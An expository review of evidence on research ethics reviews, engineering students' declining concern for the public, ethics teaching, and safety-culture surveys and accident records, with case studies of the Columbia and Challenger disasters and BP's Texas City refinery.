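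The European Union has reviewed grant proposals on a larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to its research programme listed the ethical issues they saw in their own proposals, and staff or outside experts then screened the proposals in line for funding. A funder can measure what applicants overlooked by comparing their lists with the issues the reviewers found, which isn't possible with Stanford's combined figures.

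### A template for researchers in companies

Researchers can use a template to examine their own work without a panel. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) present a 16-question template that they designed with 25 researchers from technology companies and 16 people experienced in assessing impacts. Researchers describe the project, list the people it might affect and imagine the best outcome for them. They then look for harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and intended use. Finally, they decide which harms are most serious and plan what to do about them.

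Listing these sources of harm separately makes it harder to blame bad users for everything. With face-recognition software, an operator might trust a poor match by mistake, and a stalker might look up a stranger. But a police force that correctly identifies peaceful protesters would be using the software as its developers intended.

Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the template on their own projects for a week. On average, they spent about 80 minutes on it and rated it 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5 for helping them identify negative effects. Eleven came back to it at least once. One intern was building technology for blind people and had assumed it couldn't have negative effects. While filling in the template, the intern discovered consequences "I never thought of" and decided to change the design to reduce them.

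The template led this intern to notice a harm and change a plan, although the trial ended before anyone could check the finished system. The template helped other interns less. One, who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning (training software by rewarding it), found most of the impact questions irrelevant and wrote 147 words in 25 minutes.

The trial had no comparison group, so some interns might have had the same ideas if they had spent the 80 minutes thinking without the template. Interns may also face less pressure than permanent staff. Seven said the template hadn't helped them overcome practical obstacles to considering harm, apparently because they hadn't met any.

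All 15 said they would recommend the template to others, but eight wouldn't commit to using it again, mainly because it was too long or didn't suit their field. One would fill it in if the team were going to discuss it in a meeting, but perhaps not voluntarily. Other optional tools have the same problem. For *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) built an ethics tool and asked 40 self-driving car companies for feedback on it, and nine responded.

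### Do the forms become routine?

Researchers may learn to complete a compulsory form without thinking. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics approval for studies of people has already become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. They recommend reviewing projects afterwards as well as beforehand.

*Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint introducing a benchmark for AI agents, has a conference's instructions for writing an impact statement in place of the statement itself. The instructions require a statement, but in many cases authors may copy a ready-made one, in which they acknowledge many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The authors may have replaced the instructions later, and one preprint can't show how common such carelessness is.

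The ready-made sentence is a problem even when authors use it honestly. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think seriously about harm, and ten of those 30 reasonably conclude that they have nothing to report. If those ten and the 70 who never thought about harm all copy the sentence, 80 papers will contain the same statement, and a reviewer will have no way to tell which ten reflect any thought.

There is less evidence that forms get worse with time. The analyses of NeurIPS statements cover only 2020, when the requirement was too new for researchers to have tired of it. Many statements were short and vague even then. Lack of time, unclear instructions and weak incentives explain this better than habit does, and organisers can address all three.

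Stanford's organisers noticed early on that researchers would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so they began requiring a strategy for reducing each risk, which is harder to copy from another project. Having senior people read the assessments may also help. One expert Deng and colleagues consulted said that assessments improved drastically once researchers knew their managers and some senior executives would read them. This is one person's impression, but a company could easily test it.

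Some conferences now publish the answers. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that EMNLP, a conference on language technology, would publish authors' completed checklists on responsible research with their papers. Publication should discourage careless answers, but it may also make authors less frank. Researchers already worry that admitting possible harms will hurt their chances of acceptance, and those in companies may fear for their jobs. They might raise harms in a private discussion that they would leave out of a public appendix.

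Completing a form could also make researchers less careful afterwards. Deng and colleagues warn that their template may give people false confidence that they have thought of everything. In Bartling and colleagues' market experiments, some people seemed to treat one good decision as permission for a worse one later. A researcher who has spent an hour on ethics might do the same.

None of these studies measured whether researchers still consider harm once they are no longer prompted to. To find out, a university could randomly assign half of its new doctoral students to complete a template for their first project. A year later, it could ask all of them, without mentioning ethics, what they would want to settle before starting another project. If the students who had used the template brought up more possible harms, they would have learned from it to look for harm without being asked. If both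 groups brought up equally few, the university would have to keep asking about harm at the start of every project.

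## Does engineering education raise or lower concern for the public?

Universities have several years to teach future engineers and computer scientists to think about harm unprompted, but they can also teach them not to. A student who earns marks for lowering an error rate, and none for asking whose faces are in the test data, may conclude that only the error rate is part of engineering. Researchers have found signs of both effects, though they have mostly measured what students say they value, which is easier to ask about than what students notice.

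### A decline at four colleges

In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 engineering students from their first year until 18 months after graduation. All entered college in 2003, just over half at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the rest at the University of Massachusetts, Olin College or Smith College. In surveys, the students rated how important three things were to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, social consciousness, combined how much they personally cared about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

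Students' concern for the public declined significantly during their degrees and did not recover once they started work, according to The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, which Cech co-wrote. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech 2010), an earlier analysis from the same project, reported averages for 245 students who had started in engineering and stayed. The later survey covered the three career beliefs in students' third year and social consciousness in their fourth.

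| Belief | Scale | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 1–5 | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 1–5 | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 1–5 | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 1–4 | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

The importance students placed on the consequences of technology and on how people use it fell the most. These beliefs are the most closely related to attention to harm, since an engineer who considers users unimportant is unlikely to wonder what might happen to them. Students still considered professional and ethical responsibilities almost as important as before. They could therefore leave college convinced that ethics matters, but less interested in the knowledge they would need to anticipate problems.

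The career questions are ambiguous, though. A student who spends a summer at a company where nobody asks about users may correctly conclude that understanding users doesn't get people promoted. The student's rating would then fall even if they cared as much as before. Social consciousness, which concerns what students care about personally, fell only slightly.

Students whose ratings fell could still have been aware of harm. eCampus News (2014) reports that Cech worried that students know about risks to the public but see them as irrelevant to solving an engineering problem. Some students disputed the findings, citing their own experience. If Cech is right, the degree first changes what students consider relevant, and they may later stop looking for risks they consider irrelevant.

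The study's main weakness is that it didn't compare engineers with students of other subjects. Students in every subject may start out idealistic and become less so. The engineers also started with averages above 4 out of 5 on the career questions, so their scores had far more room to fall than to rise. Most of them would have graduated around 2007, before the recent push to teach ethics in computing courses.

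### Did the programmes cause it?

Cech also asked students how important various things were to their programme, from 1 (very unimportant) to 4 (very important). In the third year, foundations in maths and science averaged 3.76 and innovation 3.42. Ethical and social issues averaged 2.95, broad education in the humanities and social sciences 2.98, and the policy implications of engineering 2.68. Students evidently thought social matters were less important to their programmes than technical ones, but still of some importance. The rating for ethical and social issues had risen slightly since the first year, while students' own concern had fallen.

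Students who saw more emphasis on these three social matters in their first year lost less of their concern later. Cech calls this relationship causal, but the survey can't establish that, because it measured the emphasis students perceived, and students who already care about the public may be more likely to remember a lecture on it. Together with gender and college, perceived emphasis explained only about 4% of the variation in how much the career beliefs changed, and about 6% for social consciousness. Perceived emphasis did not predict the change in how much students valued understanding how people use machines, the belief that fell most.

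Students whose rating of their programme's social emphasis fell between the first and third years had higher social consciousness in the fourth. Cech suggests that they had noticed their programme's neglect of social concerns and held on to their values. But students who gave high ratings in the first year were already more socially conscious and had further to fall, which may be a simpler explanation.

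The comparison between colleges also gives reason for doubt. Olin and Smith tried to make ethical engagement an explicit part of their new engineering programmes. In the larger sample, their students ended up with much the same beliefs as MIT students, except that Smith students gave more weight to professional and ethical responsibilities. Either these efforts were too weak to overcome the rest of the training, or emphasis matters less than Cech believes.

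### The line between technical and social work

Cech attributes the decline to a culture of disengagement, which rests on three beliefs. The first is that social and political concerns are irrelevant to "real" engineering, so engineers can and should set them aside. The second is that technical and social work are separate parts of engineering, and that the social part is less valuable. The third is that people succeed through talent, training and motivation, which makes existing social arrangements look fair. An engineer who believes this has less reason to check whether a face-recognition system's mistakes fall mainly on one group.

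The split between technical and social work is the most relevant of the three to framing. Programmers can leave people out of a formula and think about them again once the code works, but those who have learned that code is "technical" and people are "social" will expect somebody else to do that thinking.

Cech's surveys tracked students' values and their views of their programmes but didn't measure these three beliefs, which are a proposed explanation. Other research fits this explanation. The Conversation's article cites interviews from 2018 with more than 50 engineering teachers, over a quarter of whom saw ethics and effects on society as outside "real" engineering. Other researchers interviewed 26 students and observed classes and events at two programmes that emphasised public welfare. Even there, students found it hard to defend their identity as engineers and to justify nontechnical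 work as relevant to engineering. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Cech (2014)*, writes from Sweden that the three beliefs sound "eerily familiar".

*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), which tested a questionnaire about social awareness in computing, found that respondents consistently rated technical training as more important than ethical training. That ranking is reasonable for someone who needs to learn to program, but it becomes a problem if they also think an engineer can do the technical part well without considering the social part.

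Dividing the work can make sense, since a lawyer knows more about consent than most programmers do. But the lawyer may not know that a dataset contains photographs of strangers until an engineer mentions it. The division therefore works only if engineers notice when they need to ask a lawyer.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

Kifle (2020), in *Characterizing disengagement in undergraduate education at MIT*, used surveys of three undergraduate cohorts to examine how an MIT education affects students' skills and their later engagement with the public. Most of the students Cech studied also attended MIT. Data from several cohorts can help show whether Cech happened to study an unusual year, but not whether other universities have the same problem.

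*Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan for a wider test using Cech's questions, a yearly survey of engineering students at five California State University campuses starting in autumn 2025. About half of the university system's undergraduates receive federal Pell grants, which go to students with financial need, whereas family income in Cech's sample averaged about $99,000 a year. Wilson and Bowen also cite research suggesting that students of colour in science and engineering value giving back to their communities more, so these students might not disengage in the same way.

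Researchers can't see how the same students change over a degree until autumn 2028, when those who answered as first-years in autumn 2025 reach their fourth year. If they don't become less concerned, the reason could be their backgrounds or the 22 years between the two entry cohorts. The plan also covers only engineering students, so it can't show whether a decline is specific to engineering.

### Engineers who remember being taught

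*Learning to prioritize the public good* (Cech and Finelli, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of working engineers in the United States. Those who had learned about their responsibilities to the public in college engineering classes were more likely than those who hadn't to see social consequences as important in their own jobs, to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and to have acted on a concern.

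Training elsewhere in college, at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference. This is bad news for employers, because 46% of the engineers had received ethics training at work (Goldenkoff and Cech, 2024, *Left on their Own*). Nearly a third of the engineers said they had never been trained in their responsibilities to the public.

The Conversation reports that, in this survey of more than 500 engineers, those with formal training at college were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue and 52% more likely to have acted. These are relative differences. For example, if 20 of every 100 untrained engineers had noticed an issue, 26 of every 100 trained engineers would have.

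This is the most encouraging evidence about teaching, because it concerns what engineers noticed in real jobs, often years later. But it depends on engineers' memory of their training. If two engineers sat through the same lecture, perhaps only the one who cared about the subject remembers it. Dealing with a falsified safety test may also remind an engineer of the class that covered such things, so that noticing the problem led to the memory of training. Training might also teach engineers to call something an ethical issue when their colleagues noticed it too but called it a defect.

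An earlier survey of 120 engineers avoided some of these problems by giving everyone an invented case. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech and Finelli (2022) asked participants to imagine working on a phone camera and finding that their supervisor had falsified data. The researchers randomly varied what the data concerned, such as toxic materials or the camera's failure to recognise some skin tones. Engineers who recalled training in public welfare responsibility were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work or to feel uncomfortable about reporting it.

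This result suggests that teaching can weaken the split between technical and social work. It is little evidence about whether engineers notice problems themselves, because the case told participants what the supervisor had done. The researchers also randomized the cases but not the training, so the difference may exist because engineers who already cared about the public were more likely to have had the training.

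### A course at Princeton

Foster-Hanson and colleagues came closer to measuring what students notice for themselves, because only half of the scenarios in their questionnaire spelled out an ethical concern. They gave it to 67 students who had taken a semester-long course on technology ethics at Princeton in 2023, and to 315 others with similar majors and backgrounds who hadn't. The course covered moral philosophy, cases of harm, and role-plays in which students made product decisions with little information. On a seven-point scale of moral awareness, students from the course averaged 5.77 and the others 5.20.

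Foster-Hanson and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the scenarios that didn't mention a concern. They suggest that they had too few students to detect one, or that a single course isn't enough. These scenarios are the most important test of the course because, at work, a product specification doesn't come with a warning that the software could get an innocent person arrested. Students who recognise a problem only after reading a description of it may have become better judges, but they will still depend on somebody else to notice it.

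Their published figures are a little more encouraging than this conclusion. The analysis tested whether the gap between the groups was larger in one type of scenario than in the other, and it found no significant difference (p = 0.47). Across both types, the gap averaged 0.57 points. If it had been zero for unlabelled harms, the gap for labelled harms would have been

2 × 0.57 = 1.14

points, and the analysis would very probably have detected such a large contrast. So the course students probably gave higher ratings to unlabelled harms as well, although the word "ethical" in the statements may have prompted them.

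For the unlabelled products, the free-text answers are better evidence because students gave them before any such prompt. Students from the course were more likely to use terms such as "fairness" or "bias", whether or not the scenario mentioned a concern. But an ethics course also teaches students to use those terms, and the scoring apparently missed harms described in everyday words. The course may have made students better at noticing harms, but the study doesn't clearly show this.

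Self-selection could also explain the gap, since students chose the course and only about half of the 132 enrolled took part in the study. Suppose that concerned students would average 6.2 on the scale and the rest 4.8, and that the course has no effect at all. Concerned students would then have to make up this share of each group:

Course group: (5.77 − 4.8) / (6.2 − 4.8) ≈ 69%

Comparison group: (5.20 − 4.8) / (6.2 − 4.8) ≈ 29%

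That would be a big imbalance, but not an impossible one when one group has signed up for an ethics course.

The researchers had planned to check for this by surveying everyone before and after the semester, but they dropped the comparison because only 33 students from the course completed both surveys. The course students who answered the first survey resembled the other students, except that they were less open-minded, but with so few people a real difference could easily go undetected. A university with more applicants than places could solve the problem by admitting students by lottery and later testing both the winners and the losers.

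The course students were no more confident in their decisions, but they also found the products' consequences harder to predict and said they would be more likely to consult people with different experiences before deciding. These differences might matter in practice, because an engineer who expects to have missed something and asks others may learn about a harm they hadn't thought of.

Foster-Hanson and colleagues mention meta-analyses in which ethics teaching focused on reasoning changed students' moral judgments, though it is unclear which aspects of reasoning were responsible. Even a reliable effect on judgment would not show whether the teaching helps students notice moral problems, since James Rest treated noticing and judging as separate steps.

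### Ethics inside technical courses

If students learn that ethics is separate from engineering, a separate ethics course might reinforce that lesson. Several universities have therefore tried embedded ethics, which puts short ethics modules inside technical courses. Students generally like it. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that more than 80% of students in every course in Harvard's pilot found the sessions interesting. But students can enjoy a discussion without noticing more ethical problems when they next design a product.

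Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, looked for changes in students' attitudes at Northeastern University. Two philosophers taught one or two 100-minute sessions in courses on subjects such as AI and web development. In one session, students examined tools including face recognition for sources of bias and tried to anticipate the harm. The researchers compared 189 students' answers before and after the sessions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

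| Statement, in brief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Every design choice the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Check: before enrolling, I was confident I only wanted to study computing or something similar | 3.63 | 3.71 |

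The last statement serves as a check because it is about the past, so a module couldn't change whether it was true. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as agreement that designers should consider moral implications. Only agreement with the statements about values in design and about the law changed significantly more than agreement with the check. Many students already agreed strongly with the modules' aims before taking them, which limited how much the averages could improve.

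The students also agreed that the module had improved their ability to notice ethical implications (average 4.13). They didn't agree that it had made them better programmers (2.58), which the researchers take as a sign that they weren't just trying to please. But students could exaggerate how much the module taught them about ethics and still see that it taught them no programming. Nobody tested whether they noticed more ethical implications, and there was no comparison group without the module.

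Evaluations at the University of Toronto suggest that the benefits of ethics modules fade. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies there by Horton and colleagues, who measured students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. Scores rose after a first module, but taking several modules in one semester raised confidence no more than taking one. Scores fell between semesters, and another module raised them again. If attention to harm follows the same pattern, a department would do better to spread its modules over the whole degree than to put them all in the first year. However, confidence is a poor measure of attention, because students who feel able to handle ethical problems may still fail to notice them.

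What students notice also depends on what the teacher asks them to look for. Petelka, Finn and colleagues (2022), in *Principles Matter*, gave students in a computer security course at the University of Washington one of three sets of ethical principles, drawn from computer security research, a theory of human rights, or feminist writing about data. The students then used their principles to answer an ethical question. They were more likely to consider effects on marginalised groups if their principles directly prompted them to.

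This resembles a framing effect, because students on the same course paid attention to different people depending on which set of principles they had received. Only 26 of the 138 students let the researchers analyse their answers, or about nine for each set of principles, so the evidence is thin. But it suggests that students who learn one checklist well may not look for anyone who isn't on it. The students also struggled to reach confident answers from principles alone.

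### What master's students say about AI

Goldenkoff and Cech interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large American public university in 2022 and 2023. They advertised the interviews as about education and the engineering profession, so the interviews probably attracted fewer people with a special interest in ethics than a study of ethics would have. But only about 12% of those invited took part.

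Most of the students were worried about AI. They mentioned biased training data, loss of privacy, energy use, fake images and cheating by students. These were all well-known problems, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would notice in a new project. They worried most about what users might do with AI, and it is easier to worry about other people's misuse than about one's own design. Kopec and colleagues had seen something similar in their classrooms, where students often believed that technologies are just tools and that any ethical concerns are the user's responsibility.

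Some of Goldenkoff and Cech's students said that their projects were too abstract to affect society or harm users. This is the most direct sign in these interviews that abstraction can keep engineers from looking for harm. But a few of those projects may have been harmless, and the researchers don't say how many students made the argument. Other students left ethical concerns to lawyers, human resources departments or regulators. One had learned as an undergraduate that technical knowledge made a good engineer and that a legal team looked after the rest.

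More than half of the students felt unprepared to deal with an ethical problem at work, and many had never considered that they might face one. One student trusted their managers to listen but was unsure what to do if they didn't. Two-thirds of the students wanted more training in AI ethics, though one said they would be "furious" to pay for an ethics class. If these students are at all typical, educators can't justify neglecting the subject by saying that students aren't interested.

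### Choosing a first job

The job search is one of the first chances to see whether students act on what they have learned. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from programmes that taught some ethics. Respondents, who had been invited to a study of job preferences, ranked six listed considerations in a job. Pay came first (average rank 2.31) and ethical concerns came last (5.01).

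Later questions covered specific issues, such as privacy and military work. If someone was concerned about an issue but had applied to a company involved in it, the survey showed them examples of what the company had done. Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% were already at least somewhat aware of these examples. Only 55% said the information made them less likely to apply.

Many of these students, then, had noticed the harms. Some said that pay and prestige mattered more, others that every large company did such things, and many that someone else would take the job if they didn't. That last argument has the same form as "someone worse would build it", and it may be true of a junior post at a company with thousands of applicants. Many were also worried about finding any job in a bad market.

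The survey can't show that ethics teaching failed, because it didn't include a comparable group of students without such teaching. Those students might have ranked ethics just as low, or even lower if the survey had given them more options. Ranking pay first also doesn't mean that someone would accept any job. A person with rent to pay can care a lot about ethics and still rank it last.

Respondents also thought that people in their field cared less than they did. Of the final-year students and recent graduates, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought this was the prevailing view in their field. Respondents may in fact care somewhat more than their peers, because people who answer surveys without payment tend to be more socially engaged than average. But if students underestimate how much their colleagues care, they may keep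 quiet about harms they have noticed. Ethics teaching could make this worse, since the Princeton students who had taken the course were more likely than the others to think that developers put their own careers first.

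## What do safety-culture surveys measure, and do they predict accidents?

Engineers who have learned to look for harm may stop looking, or stop mentioning what they find, if their managers ask only about deadlines. Oil companies, hospitals and other organisations that do dangerous work have long surveyed their staff on how seriously their workplaces take safety. The surveys seldom test whether staff notice dangers, but researchers can compare the answers with accident records.

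### Culture, climate and the questions

Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger. Safety climate is what staff say in a survey about how much their organisation values safety. A survey captures only part of the culture, because people rarely mention habits they take for granted. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) note in *Leading and lagging* that safety specialists usually say "culture" for what organisational psychologists call "climate".

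In most questionnaires, staff rate how much they agree with a list of statements. These examples come from Payne and colleagues' survey of a manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals, and from questionnaires that Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018) describe in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*.

| Subject | Statement (quoted or paraphrased) | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | "Safety is given a high priority by management" | Any workplace |
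| Production pressure | "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety" | Trucking |
| Reporting | The site takes every safety incident seriously and investigates it | Chemical plants |
| Speaking up | "There is open communication about safety issues within this workplace" | Any workplace |
| Power to stop work | Operators can shut equipment down if a safety device fails | Chemical plants |

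These survey statements are about the organisation's priorities, so a worker could truthfully give the most favourable answer to every one and still overlook a hazard such as a corroded pipe.

One of Payne and colleagues' survey statements, that people in the respondent's area always stop to assess the hazards before a job, comes closer to measuring attention to harm. Its average rating across 62 sites was 4.2 out of 5. Sites with higher ratings did not have fewer spills and other environmental incidents in the year before the survey or the year after. All the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.04. The sites gave fairly similar ratings, which makes a link harder to detect, but people who say they look for hazards may also be wrong about how well they do it.

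### Links with behaviour and accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of results from many industries. The table shows how safety climate correlated with safe behaviour and with accidents, first for individual workers and then for groups, using the average of each group's answers.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 0.49 | 0.51 |
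| Accidents and injuries | −0.14 | −0.39 |

An individual's view of the safety climate shares about 24% of its variation with that person's safe behaviour, but only 2% with their accidents. For groups, the overlap with accidents is 15%. Jiang and colleagues later analysed 120 samples with 81,213 people and found the same correlations for individuals, 0.49 with safe behaviour and −0.14 with accidents.

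The measured link between safety climate and behaviour is probably overstated, because the same workers usually rated both the climate and their own behaviour. This bias doesn't explain the group-level link between climate and accidents, because that correlation was stronger when researchers used medical or official records (−0.42) than when they relied on workers' own reports (−0.21).

Accidents may be easier to predict for groups because people who share a view of what their managers want behave alike. Luck also matters less in a group. Suppose each worker has a 2% chance of injury this year at one plant and a 4% chance at another. Either way, a given worker will almost certainly escape injury, so one person's record hardly helps to tell the plants apart. But for a team of 100, the chance of a year without any injuries is

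0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% at the safer plant, and 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2% at the other

An AI lab that wants to learn something from a climate survey should therefore compare teams.

### Which came first?

A worker who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably think less of the company's commitment to safety. So if researchers survey workers about safety climate today and compare the answers with last year's accidents, they may be measuring how accidents affect opinions. Studies that measure climate first and then count later accidents are better evidence that climate affects accidents, but they take longer and are much rarer.

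In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that related safety climate to earlier injuries from those that related it to later ones. Of the 53 results they collected, 42 used earlier injuries. For groups, climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries at −0.29 with later climate. They call this difference very small, and with so few groups it could easily be due to chance. Climate and injuries probably affect each other.

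For individuals, they found only one study that measured safety climate before accidents. Jiang and colleagues had more data, and in their analysis the correlation between climate and accidents was about 0.13 closer to zero when climate was measured first. Since the average correlation was only −0.14, one person's answers may be almost useless for predicting whether that person will have an accident. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found a stronger link when climate was measured first, but it mixed individual and group scores.

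Even measuring climate first doesn't settle the matter, because dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous. Suppose a group's injuries in one year correlate at 0.8 with its injuries in the next. If past injuries lower the climate score, and climate itself has no effect at all, climate will still correlate with later injuries at

−0.29 × 0.8 ≈ −0.23

This is almost exactly what Beus and colleagues found. The 0.8 is invented and probably too high for small groups. Using 0.5 gives a result of about −0.15, which leaves more for climate to explain. Researchers can account for earlier accidents by comparing groups that had similar accident records before the survey.

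The correlation with injuries also depends on what the survey asks. Perceived management commitment to safety predicted later injuries more consistently than any other factor Beus and colleagues examined (a correlation of −0.30). Many questionnaires also ask how risky the job is, which can inflate the correlation, because people in dangerous jobs, such as firefighters, can get hurt even when their safety climate is excellent.

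Payne and colleagues compared their 12 statements with four categories of environmental incident, before and after the survey, which gives 96 correlations. Seven were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce about

96 × 0.05 ≈ 5

All seven correlations were in the expected direction, and four of them concerned routine housekeeping, so they probably aren't all due to chance. The strongest (−0.42) linked good housekeeping to fewer moderately serious incidents the following year. Whether operators felt able to shut equipment down had no detectable relationship with these incidents. Most of the statements that sound important for preventing a disaster predicted them poorly.

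### Reading one hospital's results

Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. A company that punishes people who report accidents may therefore have a better accident record than a more open company.

Alaska Psychiatric Institute's *Patient Safety Culture Survey* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. In 2026, 139 staff (49% of those surveyed) answered, up from 124 (46%) the year before. The table shows some of the scores as percentages of favourable answers.

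| Area | 2025 | 2026 | National benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten areas | 68% | 71% | Not given |
| Reporting safety events | 57% | 80% | 70% |
| Support from supervisors | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| Support from hospital management | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Response to error | 66% | 60% | 65% |
| Staffing and pace of work | 61% | 55% | 63% |

The 51% who didn't answer could change the picture. Let x be the score they would have given. The average for all staff would be back at 68% if

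0.49 × 71 + 0.51x = 68, which means x ≈ 65

The overall improvement would disappear if the half of staff who didn't answer were only six points less favourable than those who did, which is plausible. For the reporting score to fall back to 57%, they would have to score about 35%, or 45 points lower than those who answered. That seems unlikely, although fear of retaliation could keep the unhappiest people from answering. The 2025 figures also lack answers from some staff, so nobody can be sure how much views changed across all staff.

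The higher reporting score doesn't mean that more patients came to harm. On the standard American hospital questionnaire, whose ten areas match Alaska's, this part asks how often staff report mistakes that didn't hurt the patient. It therefore measures people's impression of how openly the hospital handles mistakes. The number of reports would be harder to interpret, because

reports = mistakes × share of mistakes that staff report

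If a hospital has 100 mistakes a year and staff go from reporting 57% of them to reporting 80%, reports will rise 40%, from 57 to 80, although the hospital has not become more dangerous. To tell whether staff are making more mistakes or just reporting more of them, the hospital needs a count of mistakes that doesn't depend on reports, such as a review of a random sample of patients' records.

Alaska Psychiatric Institute sees the rise as a sign of growing transparency. But only 46% of respondents felt that the hospital didn't treat event reports as write-ups of individual staff, and written comments repeatedly mentioned fear of retaliation for reporting concerns. Staff may be reporting more because managers insist on it. If staff are then blamed for what they report, the rise may not last.

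Research on other hospitals is encouraging but inconsistent. In *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 34 studies and found that 76% linked better survey scores to fewer adverse events, meaning harm or potential harm from care. That percentage gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. One study covered only seven hospitals and reported correlations as strong as −0.96, which is hard to believe. In another, units with better scores for management support reported more falls, perhaps because staff there felt safer reporting them.

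A study of 62 emergency departments examined nearly 10,000 patients' charts instead of relying on reports. It found no link between safety climate and preventable harm, but departments with better climate scores intercepted more mistakes before they reached a patient. Of the results in the review, this comes closest to linking climate with attention to harm, because someone has to notice a mistake to stop it.

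### How a danger becomes normal

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had stopped treating it as a threat to the flight in progress and saw it as a "turnaround" problem, meaning damage to repair before the next flight.

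This framing affected who had to worry. Engineers raised concerns while Columbia was in orbit, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers gave these less weight than their belief that foam couldn't hurt the shuttle and the need to keep to the schedule. NASA had set a date for delivering Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, and distributed a screen saver that counted down to it. A commentary on SpaceRef uses the screen saver to argue that workers learn what matters from what leaders keep emphasising, regardless of the safety slogans.

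Past success was also misleading. Suppose a foam strike has a 1 in 50 chance of destroying a shuttle. The probability that 20 strikes in a row do no serious damage is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

Twenty safe landings are therefore what one should expect, even though almost nobody would accept a risk of 1 in 50 on each flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a similar process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to think it was tolerable and approved the next flight. They then judged later damage against what they had already accepted. If engineers accept damage 10% worse at each review than at the one before, the limit nearly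 doubles after seven reviews (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), although they never approve a large change at any one review.

Vaughan argued that these engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. This differs from moral disengagement and ethical fading. They had noticed the damage and discussed it in detail, but as they learned more from each flight, they gradually stopped seeing it as a warning. An AI lab could stop seeing warnings in the same way if it accepts a slightly worse safety-test result before each release because the previous model caused no known trouble.

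An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then paid for an inquiry by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, James Baker. Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal that the panel found BP had greatly reduced personal injuries and had mistaken this for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

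An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose slips and falls injure 100 people a year at a refinery, and there is a 1% annual chance of an explosion that would injure 170. The expected number of injuries is

100 + 0.01 × 170 = 101.7

If the company halves the slips and falls while neglected maintenance makes an explosion three times as likely, the expected number becomes

50 + 0.03 × 170 = 55.1

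Injuries have fallen by almost half, and in 97 years out of 100 the company will see no sign of the greater danger. An AI company that tracks only users' complaints could be misled in the same way about the risk of a rare but disastrous failure.

Inquiries like these explain individual disasters well, but they start from organisations that had one. Many organisations have tight schedules and tolerate small deviations without a fatal accident. The Baker Panel allows a partial comparison because it examined five refineries, only one of which had just had an explosion. According to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's US Refineries*, the panel found that all five tolerated serious deviations from safe practice. So such a culture may make a disaster more likely, but knowing that it exists isn't enough to predict where or when one will happen.

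### Can an organisation change how people behave?

In 2002 the psychologist Dov Zohar published an experiment that tested whether leadership matters by trying to change it, using 33 groups of equipment-maintenance workers. In some groups, Zohar regularly asked workers about their recent conversations with their supervisor and told the supervisor each week how often safety had come up. More senior managers saw the same figures and made clear that safety took priority.

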